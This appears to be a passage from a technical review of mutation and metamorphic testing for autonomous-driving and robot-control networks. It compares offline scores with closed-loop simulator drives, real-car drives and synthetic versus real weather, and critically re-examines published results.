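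Geometric mutations are the largest gap in this evidence. VIF doesn't apply to them because, like DeepHunter's filter, it has trouble with moved pixels. Shen and colleagues leave them to future work. DeepJanus comes closest to filling the gap, since it bends the strokes of digits, which moves their pixels. Of its valid handwritten digits, 93% kept their label. On house numbers, it also turned a colour photograph into a black and white drawing, so the house number result mixes geometry with style.

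For inserted objects and new backgrounds, the main human evidence is still the false-alarm check by Woodlief and colleagues and the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected. Neither provides a limit like the ones for frost and noise. The method used to set those limits could also set one for rotation, without using VIF. Researchers would show people photographs at a range of angles, with the originals as a control, and find the angle at which their answers begin to change. For the digit 6, that angle would be well below 180°, where it looks like a 9.

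## Driving tests in simulation

In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated car, so every steering angle changes the next camera image. The tester can therefore see whether a mutation makes the car leave the road. This can't be determined by confirming that a foggy photograph still shows a left-hand bend, or by measuring offline that the network steers 3° differently in the fog. In a closed-loop test, the metamorphic relation can also cover a whole drive. If the car completes a road with the original images, it should also complete it with mutated ones.

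### How errors build up or cancel out

Feedback can make an error harmless or dangerous. Suppose a network steers slightly too far left, with a constant error of b degrees, but also steers back towards the centre by k degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. The car drifts left until the correction equals the error, at a distance from the centre of

y = b / k

If the network steers 1° too far left at the lane centre (b = 1°) and corrects by 2° per metre of drift (k = 2° per metre), the car settles half a metre left of centre and stays in its lane. If fog hides the lane edges and weakens the correction to 0.5° per metre, the car settles 2 metres from the centre, outside most lanes. An offline test could miss this change because its frames normally come from a human driver who stayed near the centre, where the network's error is still 1°.

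*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared offline and online tests of three Udacity steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, on 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5°, and passed the online, closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Of the 194 cases that passed offline, 150 failed online. Only two cases failed offline but passed online, both on roads too short for the car to drift a full metre. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off-centre.

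The offline limit was probably too high, which inflates the disagreement. The researchers calculated that an error of 2.5° would take a car a metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling straight at 2.5° off course, but a constant steering error keeps turning the car. If the angles refer to the front wheels and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the car would drift about 4 metres in that time, and an error of about 0.6° would be enough for one metre.

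Some offline scores predict driving performance much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for recent systems that plan a path instead of a single steering angle. Across seven systems, the average distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight systems. Progress may matter because small delays accumulate. A car that drives slightly too slowly can miss a green light, wait, and eventually run out of time.

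### Thirty-two mutations in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared image mutations in closed-loop driving. Of their 38 mutations, they dropped five as invalid for driving: rotation, shear, reflection, artistic style transfer and cycle-consistent networks. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per frame, while one simulator produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. That delay could have caused failures even with a perfect driving network.

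DAVE-2, a convolutional network that controls steering and speed, drove ten roads at five levels of mutation severity, which gave 50 drives for each mutation in each simulator. The simulators were Udacity's and Donkey Car, which models a radio-controlled car one-sixteenth the size of a real one. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. DAVE-2 completed every road in both simulators on unmodified images, so each failure with a mutation violated the metamorphic relation.

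In a separate offline test, the researchers ran SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel, on street scenes altered with most of the same mutations. Its score, the average overlap between its labeled regions and the correct ones, was 0.66 without mutations.

| Mutation | Udacity, drives completed (%) | Donkey Car, drives completed (%) | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 64 | Not tested |
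| False colour (swapped, inverted or averaged channels) | 24 | 82 | 0.50 |
| Snow overlay | 30 | 96 | 0.64 |
| Fog overlay | 54 | 90 | 0.56 |
| Scaling | 70 | 46 | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 86 | 98 | 0.43 |
| Contrast | 90 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 96 | 100 | 0.41 |

Impulse noise was among the worst mutations for segmentation but nearly harmless for driving, possibly because the dots land in new places in every frame. The steering errors they cause would then point left about as often as right and largely cancel out. If each frame has an independent error of typically 3°, the average over 20 frames is typically 3 / √20 ≈ 0.7°. False colour or a shifted image is more likely to push the steering the same way in every frame.

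The results for Gaussian noise fit this explanation. In Udacity, DAVE-2 still completed 86% of the drives, but a measure of the car's side-to-side wobble rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. However, the driving and segmentation tests used different networks and images, so DAVE-2 may tolerate noise better than SegFormer. Running DAVE-2 offline on frames from the same roads would have distinguished between the two explanations.

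Across the mutations used in both tests, the correlation between segmentation overlap and completed drives, calculated from the published figures, was only 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car, so a developer could not have used SegFormer's scores to guess which mutations would make DAVE-2 fail.

Even closed-loop figures need careful interpretation. Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated driving times only from completed drives. With the snow overlay in Udacity, the average fell from 97 to 33 seconds, perhaps because the car completed only the short, easy roads. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a worse problem in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark whose comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still.

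### What the exclusions do to the comparison

The experiment compares 29 pixel mutations, including snow and fog overlays, with three geometric ones: translation, scaling and elastic distortion. It has no style mutations because artistic styles and cycle-consistent networks were dropped. The list never included inserted objects or replaced backgrounds.

Translation and scaling look much more damaging than the pixel mutations. On average, DAVE-2 completed 45% of drives in Udacity and 55% in Donkey Car under translation and scaling, compared with 75% and 87% under pixel mutations. Elastic distortion had almost no effect, so including it raises the geometric averages to 63% and 70%.

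But some of the translation failures may be false alarms. Shifting the picture sideways looks much like turning the camera slightly. A good network would steer towards where the road appears to be, so the car would drift the wrong way. In an offline test this would change one steering angle, but in a closed-loop test the shift remains in every frame, so the images never show the car's true position. Scaling has a similar problem because it makes a distant bend look closer.

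The exclusion of rotation seems too strict by comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues give the example of an upside-down picture, which nobody could drive from. But a loose camera mount could easily tilt the picture by 2°, and people would still understand the scene. The researchers could have set a maximum angle by eye, as they did for the severity of the other mutations. The experiment leaves out some reasonable geometric tests and keeps at least one doubtful one, so its averages can't show whether geometric mutations find more faults.

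### Failures that belong to one simulator

The snow overlay stopped DAVE-2 in 70% of drives in Udacity and 4% in Donkey Car. Across all the mutations, the correlation between the two simulators' completion rates is about 0.35. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest the cars' physics explain the difference. Udacity models the friction between the wheels and the road, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from its current movement and the driving commands. But they used a different trained version of DAVE-2 in each simulator, so the networks may have had different weaknesses.

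Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, reduced this problem by training three lane-keeping networks on images from all three of their simulators, Udacity, Donkey Car and BeamNG. They searched for road shapes that made the networks leave their lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two simulators.

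When the search used a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures recurred in the other two. Searching for roads that caused failures in two simulators at once raised the average to 70%. But the second check was easier to pass, because a failure had to recur in all five repeat drives in only one other simulator instead of two.

These tests changed the road, not the image, so the 47% doesn't directly apply to fog or false colour. Still, a tester should probably repeat a failed drive in another simulator before treating the failure as a fault in the network. A failure that occurs in only one simulator could still be genuine, since that simulator's physics may be closer to the real car's.

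### Retraining on mutated drives

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further on mutated drives and tested it on different roads in the Udacity simulator. The simulator generated the test weather, drawing rain and snow in the scene. The share of roads the car completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 42% to 78% in rain. The paper gives 15 test roads, but the percentages fit 14, which would mean the car completed eight roads in fog instead of two.

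Driving in ordinary conditions also improved from 64% to 78%, a gain of two roads. The ride became less smooth, and the wobble measure rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. Similar retraining for segmentation raised SegFormer's overlap from 0.39 to 0.65 in simulated rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog.

The mutations may not account for all of the improvement. While DAVE-2 drove the training roads, an autopilot continuously recorded the steering and speed it would have chosen, so the training data showed how to recover when the car drifted. Recordings of good driving rarely show this. *LaWanle* (2026) describes recovery examples as a standard remedy for errors that compound when a network copies human driving. Retraining another copy of DAVE-2 on the same roads without mutations would have shown how much the recovery examples and new roads contributed.

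*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the software behind these experiments. The software can overlay videos of rain, snow or smoke, so the weather moves naturally from one frame to the next. It can also imitate droplets that land on the camera lens and slide down it, or apply a mutation only to the pixels that most influenced the network's output, such as those of a lane marking.

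The software can also search for combinations of mutation, severity and road shape that cause failures. The search treats the type of mutation as a number, which requires ranking the types by strength. Leonhard and colleagues based their ranking on 2,450 scenarios in Udacity and Donkey Car. The software now supports a third simulator, CARLA, but results from the first two agree only weakly, so the strongest mutations in the ranking may not be the strongest in CARLA.

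### Repainting the world around the road

Simulators limit which semantic mutations a tester can make. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11 metamorphic relations in CARLA, including one in which the car should slow down when day turns to night. The study had to leave out a relation that replaces buildings with trees, because CARLA's map is fixed.

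Baresi and colleagues avoid this limit by repainting each camera image before it reaches the network, while the simulator still calculates the car's movement in the original scene. They tested the three diffusion methods described earlier: instruction editing, inpainting, and inpainting with refinement. They selected nine of 52 conditions (seasons, places, times of day and kinds of weather) based on how much the repainted images differed from the networks' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes differed least; autumn, desert and winter scenes differed more; and dust storm, forest and night scenes differed most.

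Diffusion models are too slow to repaint images at normal driving speed. They took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image. With the simulator paused while it waited for them, a drive of 2,000 steps took 53 to 77 minutes instead of 16. The models could also be inconsistent, painting a different desert in each frame. The researchers therefore trained a small cycle-consistent network to imitate each combination of method and condition, using 2,000 pairs of original and repainted images. This knowledge distillation reduced the time to 12 milliseconds per image and made the images more consistent. A drive then took 2% longer than normal.

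The automatic road check rejects an image if the match between the old and new road areas is below 0.9. To evaluate it, 35 people compared the roads in pairs of original and repainted images, and at least two-thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs. The check had accepted 51 of these, and people judged that the road had changed in 3 of them, or about 6%. The paper reports 3% because it divides by all 87 pairs, including the 36 that the check had rejected. People judged the road unchanged in 16 of those 36. The survey doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the drives, because it used images from the diffusion models, while the networks drove on images from the faster imitators.

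Four lane-keeping networks drove in Udacity under each condition, for 108 drives in total. They left the lane or hit something 600 times:

| Method | Diffusion images rejected (%) | Failures, close to training | Failures, in between | Failures, distant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48 | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | Under 1 | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting and refinement | 12 | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

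The simulator's own weather and times of day produced only 31 failures. Baresi and colleagues describe the repainted images as a twentyfold improvement, but the simulator has far fewer built-in conditions, so these were probably tested in fewer drives. The locations of the failures are better evidence that repainting adds something. One network failed in up to 87.5% of the track's sections with repainted images, while no network failed in more than 17.5% under the simulator's own conditions.

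Instruction editing caused the most failures partly because it changed the images most. For the distant conditions, its images were nearly three times as hard for an autoencoder to reconstruct as those from the other methods. For the conditions close to training, images from all three methods were about equally hard to reconstruct, and the gap in failures was smaller, with 35 for instruction editing against 12 and 22 for the other two. People also rated the instruction-edited images as less realistic, so some of these failures may be weak evidence of how a system would drive in a real desert or at night.

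The failures also differed by type of network. Across the three convolutional networks, instruction editing caused 362 failures and inpainting caused 64, a ratio of nearly six to one. In the one vision transformer, they caused 49 and 33. The transformer appeared less sensitive to editing than the convolutional networks, but more sensitive to inpainted surroundings than two of the three. This fits the earlier argument that attention lets distant parts of an image affect the result, though one transformer is too few to establish a general difference.

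Retraining on the repainted images reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by an average of 35%, and by 82% in one fog test.

Baresi and colleagues also tried the method in CARLA with InterFuser, a system that combines three cameras with LiDAR and handles traffic and junctions. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in ten scenarios without repainting, but ran 25 red lights and had three collisions with repainting. The automatic check compared the areas covered by roads, pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights, but not the colour of the lights. If the fast network turned a red light grey or green, the image could pass the check while giving InterFuser no indication that it should stop. A person would need to look at the images before counting those 25 cases as faults.

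### Robots that follow written instructions

Whole-drive relations also suit other machines that act on visual input. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" into robot movements. Simulators usually check only whether the robot achieved its goal, so a robot can pass even if it bumps into a bowl on the way.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compared the robot's path before and after a change. They started from 1,864 simulated runs in which a robot had completed its task, and applied five relations to each one, for 9,320 follow-up tests:

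| Change | Expected path |
|---|---|
| Replace "pick" with a synonym such as "grab" | About the same |
| Add an irrelevant object | About the same |
| Change the brightness slightly | About the same |
| Tell the robot not to do the task | Clearly different |
| Move the target object | Different by an amount that fits the move |

The experiment used the Fréchet distance to measure the difference between paths. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if neither may turn back. If a robot follows the same route 15 centimetres to one side, the Fréchet distance between its path and the original is about 15 centimetres. The experiment covered five models, two robots and four tasks, with tolerances of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres.

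Adding an irrelevant object exposed the most violations, and at the 30-centimetre tolerance it had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Telling the robot not to do the task had the highest rate in four of the others. Synonyms and brightness changes generally caused fewer violations.

The overall violation rates are less informative because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances from the results. They chose 10, 20 and 30 centimetres because about 20%, 50% and 80% of the measured distances fell below them. About 77%, 48% and 25% of tests then ended in a violation, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% those cut-offs would suggest. The ranking of the relations is more useful because it shows which changes moved the robots furthest from the expected path.

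At the middle tolerance, the path test flagged 1,991 runs that had passed the goal check. Two experts reviewed a sample of failures and found that the path test also revealed collisions, shaky movements and needless detours. But a different path isn't necessarily worse, and some models generate their movements partly at random. Repeating each unchanged task would have shown how much the path varies from run to run.

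The result for irrelevant objects favours semantic mutations over pixel mutations, using the same robots and measure. The simulator drew each new object as part of the scene, so cut-out edges can't explain the result. But Valle and colleagues placed the object only 10 centimetres from the target, close enough that a careful robot might move its gripper around it. They also kept the brightness change small, so the two mutations may have differed in severity. Placing the same object at several distances would show whether the robot was avoiding an obstacle or reacting to an object that should not affect its path.

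## Driving tests with a real car

The same mutation can give different results in different simulators, as the snow overlay showed, so it matters how a real car behaves. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulated, mixed-reality and real tests, but with a small-scale vehicle. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) fed mutated images and laser scans to a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street.

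They collected 41 camera mutations and 31 LiDAR mutations. They first applied them offline to recorded data, then timed them on the car's own computers, and finally used them in 119 live tests. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand side.

Two systems drove the car in turn. The first was a camera-based steering network modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on 292,000 images recorded on the same street, plus mirrored copies with the steering reversed. The second, Autoware Mini, uses LiDAR. It removes the laser points that belong to the ground, groups the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and uses a map to plan a path around the boxes. The clustering involves no training, so its failures can't come from a learned weakness.

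The metamorphic relation covers the whole drive, as in the simulator tests. The researchers began each test at the highest severity and moved down a level only after a failure. They recorded five types of failure:

- Erratic start: the steering swings so wildly at the beginning that the drive can't get going.
- Understeer: the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outwards.
- Oversteer: the car turns too sharply.
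- Out of road: small errors add up on a straight stretch until the car leaves its lane.
- Collision: the car touches a fixed obstacle, usually a parked car.

### Mutations that were too slow

The camera delivers 30 images a second and the LiDAR five scans a second, so a mutation must finish within 33 milliseconds for an image or 200 milliseconds for a scan. The fog filter for the camera took 288 milliseconds, and at 20 km/h the car travels 1.6 metres in that time.

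Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore dropped 16 of the 72 mutations from the road tests. For the camera, they dropped rain, fog, zoom blur, one type of noise and a filter that scrambles the picture's structure. For the LiDAR, they dropped rotation, scaling, shear, two mutations of individual objects, and all six detailed models of rain, fog and snow. The slowest snow model took 36 seconds per scan.

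To replace the weather models, the researchers wrote a simpler version that deletes points at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the severity. With α = 0.03 per metre, 74% of the points survive at 10 metres and 22% at 50 metres. The program also adds stray points close to the sensor, to imitate laser light reflected by droplets.

The simple fog made the system lose more obstacles offline than the detailed fog models did. The researchers call it more effective, but it may just be harsher, and they didn't compare it with scans from real fog. They dropped rotation, scaling and shear because the software was too slow, so the absence of these mutations isn't evidence that they are harmless. Rotating a point takes only a few multiplications, so faster code could probably make them usable again.

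### Steering by camera

The offline test measured how much each mutation changed the steering command across 3,840 recorded images. The unit appears to be radians of steering wheel rotation, because the paper equates 3.14 with half a turn. If so, an average squared error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 radians, or 18°, and an average squared error of 0.80 corresponds to 51°.

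Some mutations with small errors stopped the car, while others with much larger errors didn't:

| Mutation | Average squared error offline | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at top severity |
| Edge overlay | 0.65 | Completed at top severity |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Completed at top severity |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteered at severities 3 to 5 |
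| Object overlay | 0.25 | Oversteered at severities 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteered at severities 3 to 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at severity 5 after 96% of the route |

Two of these mismatches are weaker than they look. The high-pass filter, which removes smooth shading and keeps fine detail, had nearly the same offline error at every severity, and the car completed the route at severity 4. With only one drive at each level, a collision just before the finish could be bad luck. The edge overlay's offline error fell as severity rose, so the only level the car drove also had the smallest error. Histogram equalisation let the car finish but caused the shakiest steering of any completed drive.

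Across all 36 camera mutations that reached the road, the published results show a more orderly pattern:

| Average squared error offline | Mutations driven | Failed at top severity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.11 to 1 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.10 or less | 13 | 2 |

A large offline error was therefore a reliable warning in this experiment. Offline tests were much less useful in the middle group, where they were little better than chance.

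Lambertenghi and colleagues put more emphasis on the mismatch between offline error and failure on the road. They found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the two, but the five worst cases in each ranking didn't overlap. The lack of overlap means little if each case was driven only once, because about 36 camera drives failed and would all tie for the worst failure rate. They don't explain how they broke such ties. Even if the five worst offline cases had all failed on the road, five cases picked at random from 36 tied failures would include none of them about 45% of the time.

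The locations of the failures may matter more for comparing mutations. Noise, blur, weather, graphic patterns and colour changes all caused oversteer at one spot in the middle of the route. These very different mutations may therefore have exposed the same weakness, perhaps poor handling of one difficult bend.

### Steering around parked cars by LiDAR

For LiDAR, the main offline measure was retention, the share of the originally detected obstacles that the system still found after the mutation. It predicted the drives even less well:

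| Mutation | Obstacles kept, average (%) | Obstacles kept, worst severity (%) | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38 | 23 | Completed at the mildest of three levels |
| Random thinning of points | 74 | 65 | Completed at the strongest level |
| Simple rain | 91 | 87 | Failed at every level |
| Uniform noise | 94 | 90 | Failed at the strongest level after 10% of the route |
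| Uniform noise on objects only | 97 | 95 | Collided at every level |

Of the 20 LiDAR mutations tested on the road, 16 caused at least one failure, usually a collision. The rank correlation between lost obstacles and failures was only 0.40. The paper calls the failed setting for uniform noise "intensity 1", but the order of testing implies it was the strongest.

The researchers saw parked cars briefly vanish from the system's output and reappear, and they suggest that this confused the planner. An average detection rate doesn't show how long such gaps last. If the system misses a nearby car in 6 of 100 scans, the misses may be scattered, each lasting a fifth of a second, or consecutive, in which case the test car travels 6.7 metres without detecting the obstacle.

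The researchers measured how often the system detected vehicles within 5 metres, and the rate never fell below 94%. But they calculated it only for completed drives, so it excludes the drives where missed detections would have mattered most.

Retention also doesn't account for phantom obstacles, and neither does the obstacle count in the Apollo LiDAR test. Noise could lift road points above the ground or split one car into several clusters, and the planner might then swerve around something that isn't there. Counting the extra boxes offline would show whether phantoms explain some of the failures that retention didn't predict.

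### Real raindrops, glare and mud

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the steering network on its original images plus one mutated copy of each, with the type and severity chosen at random. They drove the old and new versions along the full street, three times each in every condition. This also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make, between real conditions and the nearest synthetic mutation on the same original network:

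| Real condition | Original network, drives completed | Retrained network, drives completed | Original network with the nearest mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Completed at top severity |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Understeered at severities 3 to 5 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Splatter caused erratic starts at severities 4 and 5 |

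Retraining helped in the four difficult conditions, where the new network completed all 12 drives and the old network completed only one. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The mutated images included synthetic raindrops, glare and splatter, so the network had trained on rough imitations of the test conditions, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other mutations. The researchers also didn't train a copy of the network for just as long on unmodified images. Extra training may explain part of the gain, since the car also kept about 14% closer to its reference path in ordinary conditions.

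The last column shows that a synthetic test can miss a real problem. The original network handled artificial raindrops at full strength but failed every time with real ones. Real rain may also have made the road wet, which alone was enough to stop two of three drives. For glare and mud, both the synthetic and real tests revealed a problem with the network, but the drives ended differently. The mutation tests also started 70 metres further along the route, and two of the three collisions in real sunshine happened before that point.

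### One street and one steering network

The training and test drives were on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars. The original network may have relied on details of that street, such as a particular hedge, that would not matter elsewhere. The camera and LiDAR results can't show which sensor is more robust, because the two systems differ in everything from their perception to their route.

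Results for one network may not hold for another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, darkness, rain and snow to street photographs and, for each of three object detectors, mapped the combinations in which it still met a minimum score. Predictions of whether a detector would pass were wrong about 1% of the time when based on its own map and 34.5% of the time when based on another detector's map.

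Li and colleagues' method could make road tests cheaper by picking each new test where the result would settle the most uncertainty. It needed about 69 tests to map 729 combinations of three weather effects. But they used only artificial weather, and they write that whether such maps hold for natural weather on a new route "remains open".

The Passat drives also don't provide enough evidence to rank the four families of mutation. Nearly all the camera mutations were pixel mutations. The only clearly geometric one was elastic distortion, and the car completed its drive with that distortion at top severity. There were no learned style changes. Object overlays came closest to a semantic mutation, and they stopped the car at the same severities as JPEG compression.

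### Synthetic weather compared with real weather

Larger comparisons of synthetic and real weather have relied on recorded images. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation networks on artificially altered street photographs and on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. They then checked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other:

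| Synthetic mutation | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic images are a reliable substitute overall. That is reasonable for a rough ranking of networks, but a developer who wants to know which network handles fog best would learn more from synthetic frost than from synthetic fog. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness mutation makes pictures lighter. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the synthetic weather is as severe as real weather, because tests with a mild mutation can rank networks correctly while understating how badly they all perform.

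Synthetic fog did little to help train detectors for real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on up to 270,000 driving images, either clear or with added fog, and tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065 out of 1, while the two trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. Training on synthetic fog and then real fog beat training on real fog alone only after they raised the learning rate tenfold, and then by at most 0.012.

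The tasks were very different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of retraining on the Passat. The steering network was trained on dozens of mutations and tested on the same street it was trained on. For the detectors, fog was the only mutation used in training, and the test photographs came from another region. The change of region probably explains why even the detector trained on clear images scored so low.

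Mohamed and Huang also showed people pairs of foggy images, one from their own program and one from an older method. People found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet detectors trained on the new fog did no better on real fog than those trained on the older kind, so looking realistic to people is evidently not enough to make a synthetic image useful for training.

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded real snow and fog around Beijing and compared them with simulated versions, some made with the same two software libraries that supplied the Passat's LiDAR mutations. A camera-based detector trained in clear weather scored 7.9 out of 100 for finding cars in real fog, but between 22.7 and 30.6 in simulated fog. The gap was small in light snow, where the detector scored 25.2 in real snow and 21.8 to 31.4 in simulated snow. Snow was also much easier to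 imitate than fog in the segmentation results.

The LiDAR results don't reliably show whether simulated weather is too harsh, because the real and simulated tests used different scenes. The detector scored 54.1 in real light snow and at most 33.2 in simulated light snow. The same 33.2 recurs under several simulated conditions, which suggests that it is the score on unaltered scans. If so, the detector did better in real snow than in clear weather in the other scenes, which means the real snow scenes were easier. The use of different scenes also weakens the camera comparison, though the gap in fog is large.

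Spraying real water over a test track avoids artificial images, but the spray may not match natural rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from a German facility where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced only about 31. They measured the rain at 45 points in their own 2.4 by 7.2 metre test area and found that it varied under a single setting. They therefore recommend describing a test by the rain along the sensor's viewing path. Even on the two best paths, the sizes and speeds of the drops only partly matched those of natural rain.
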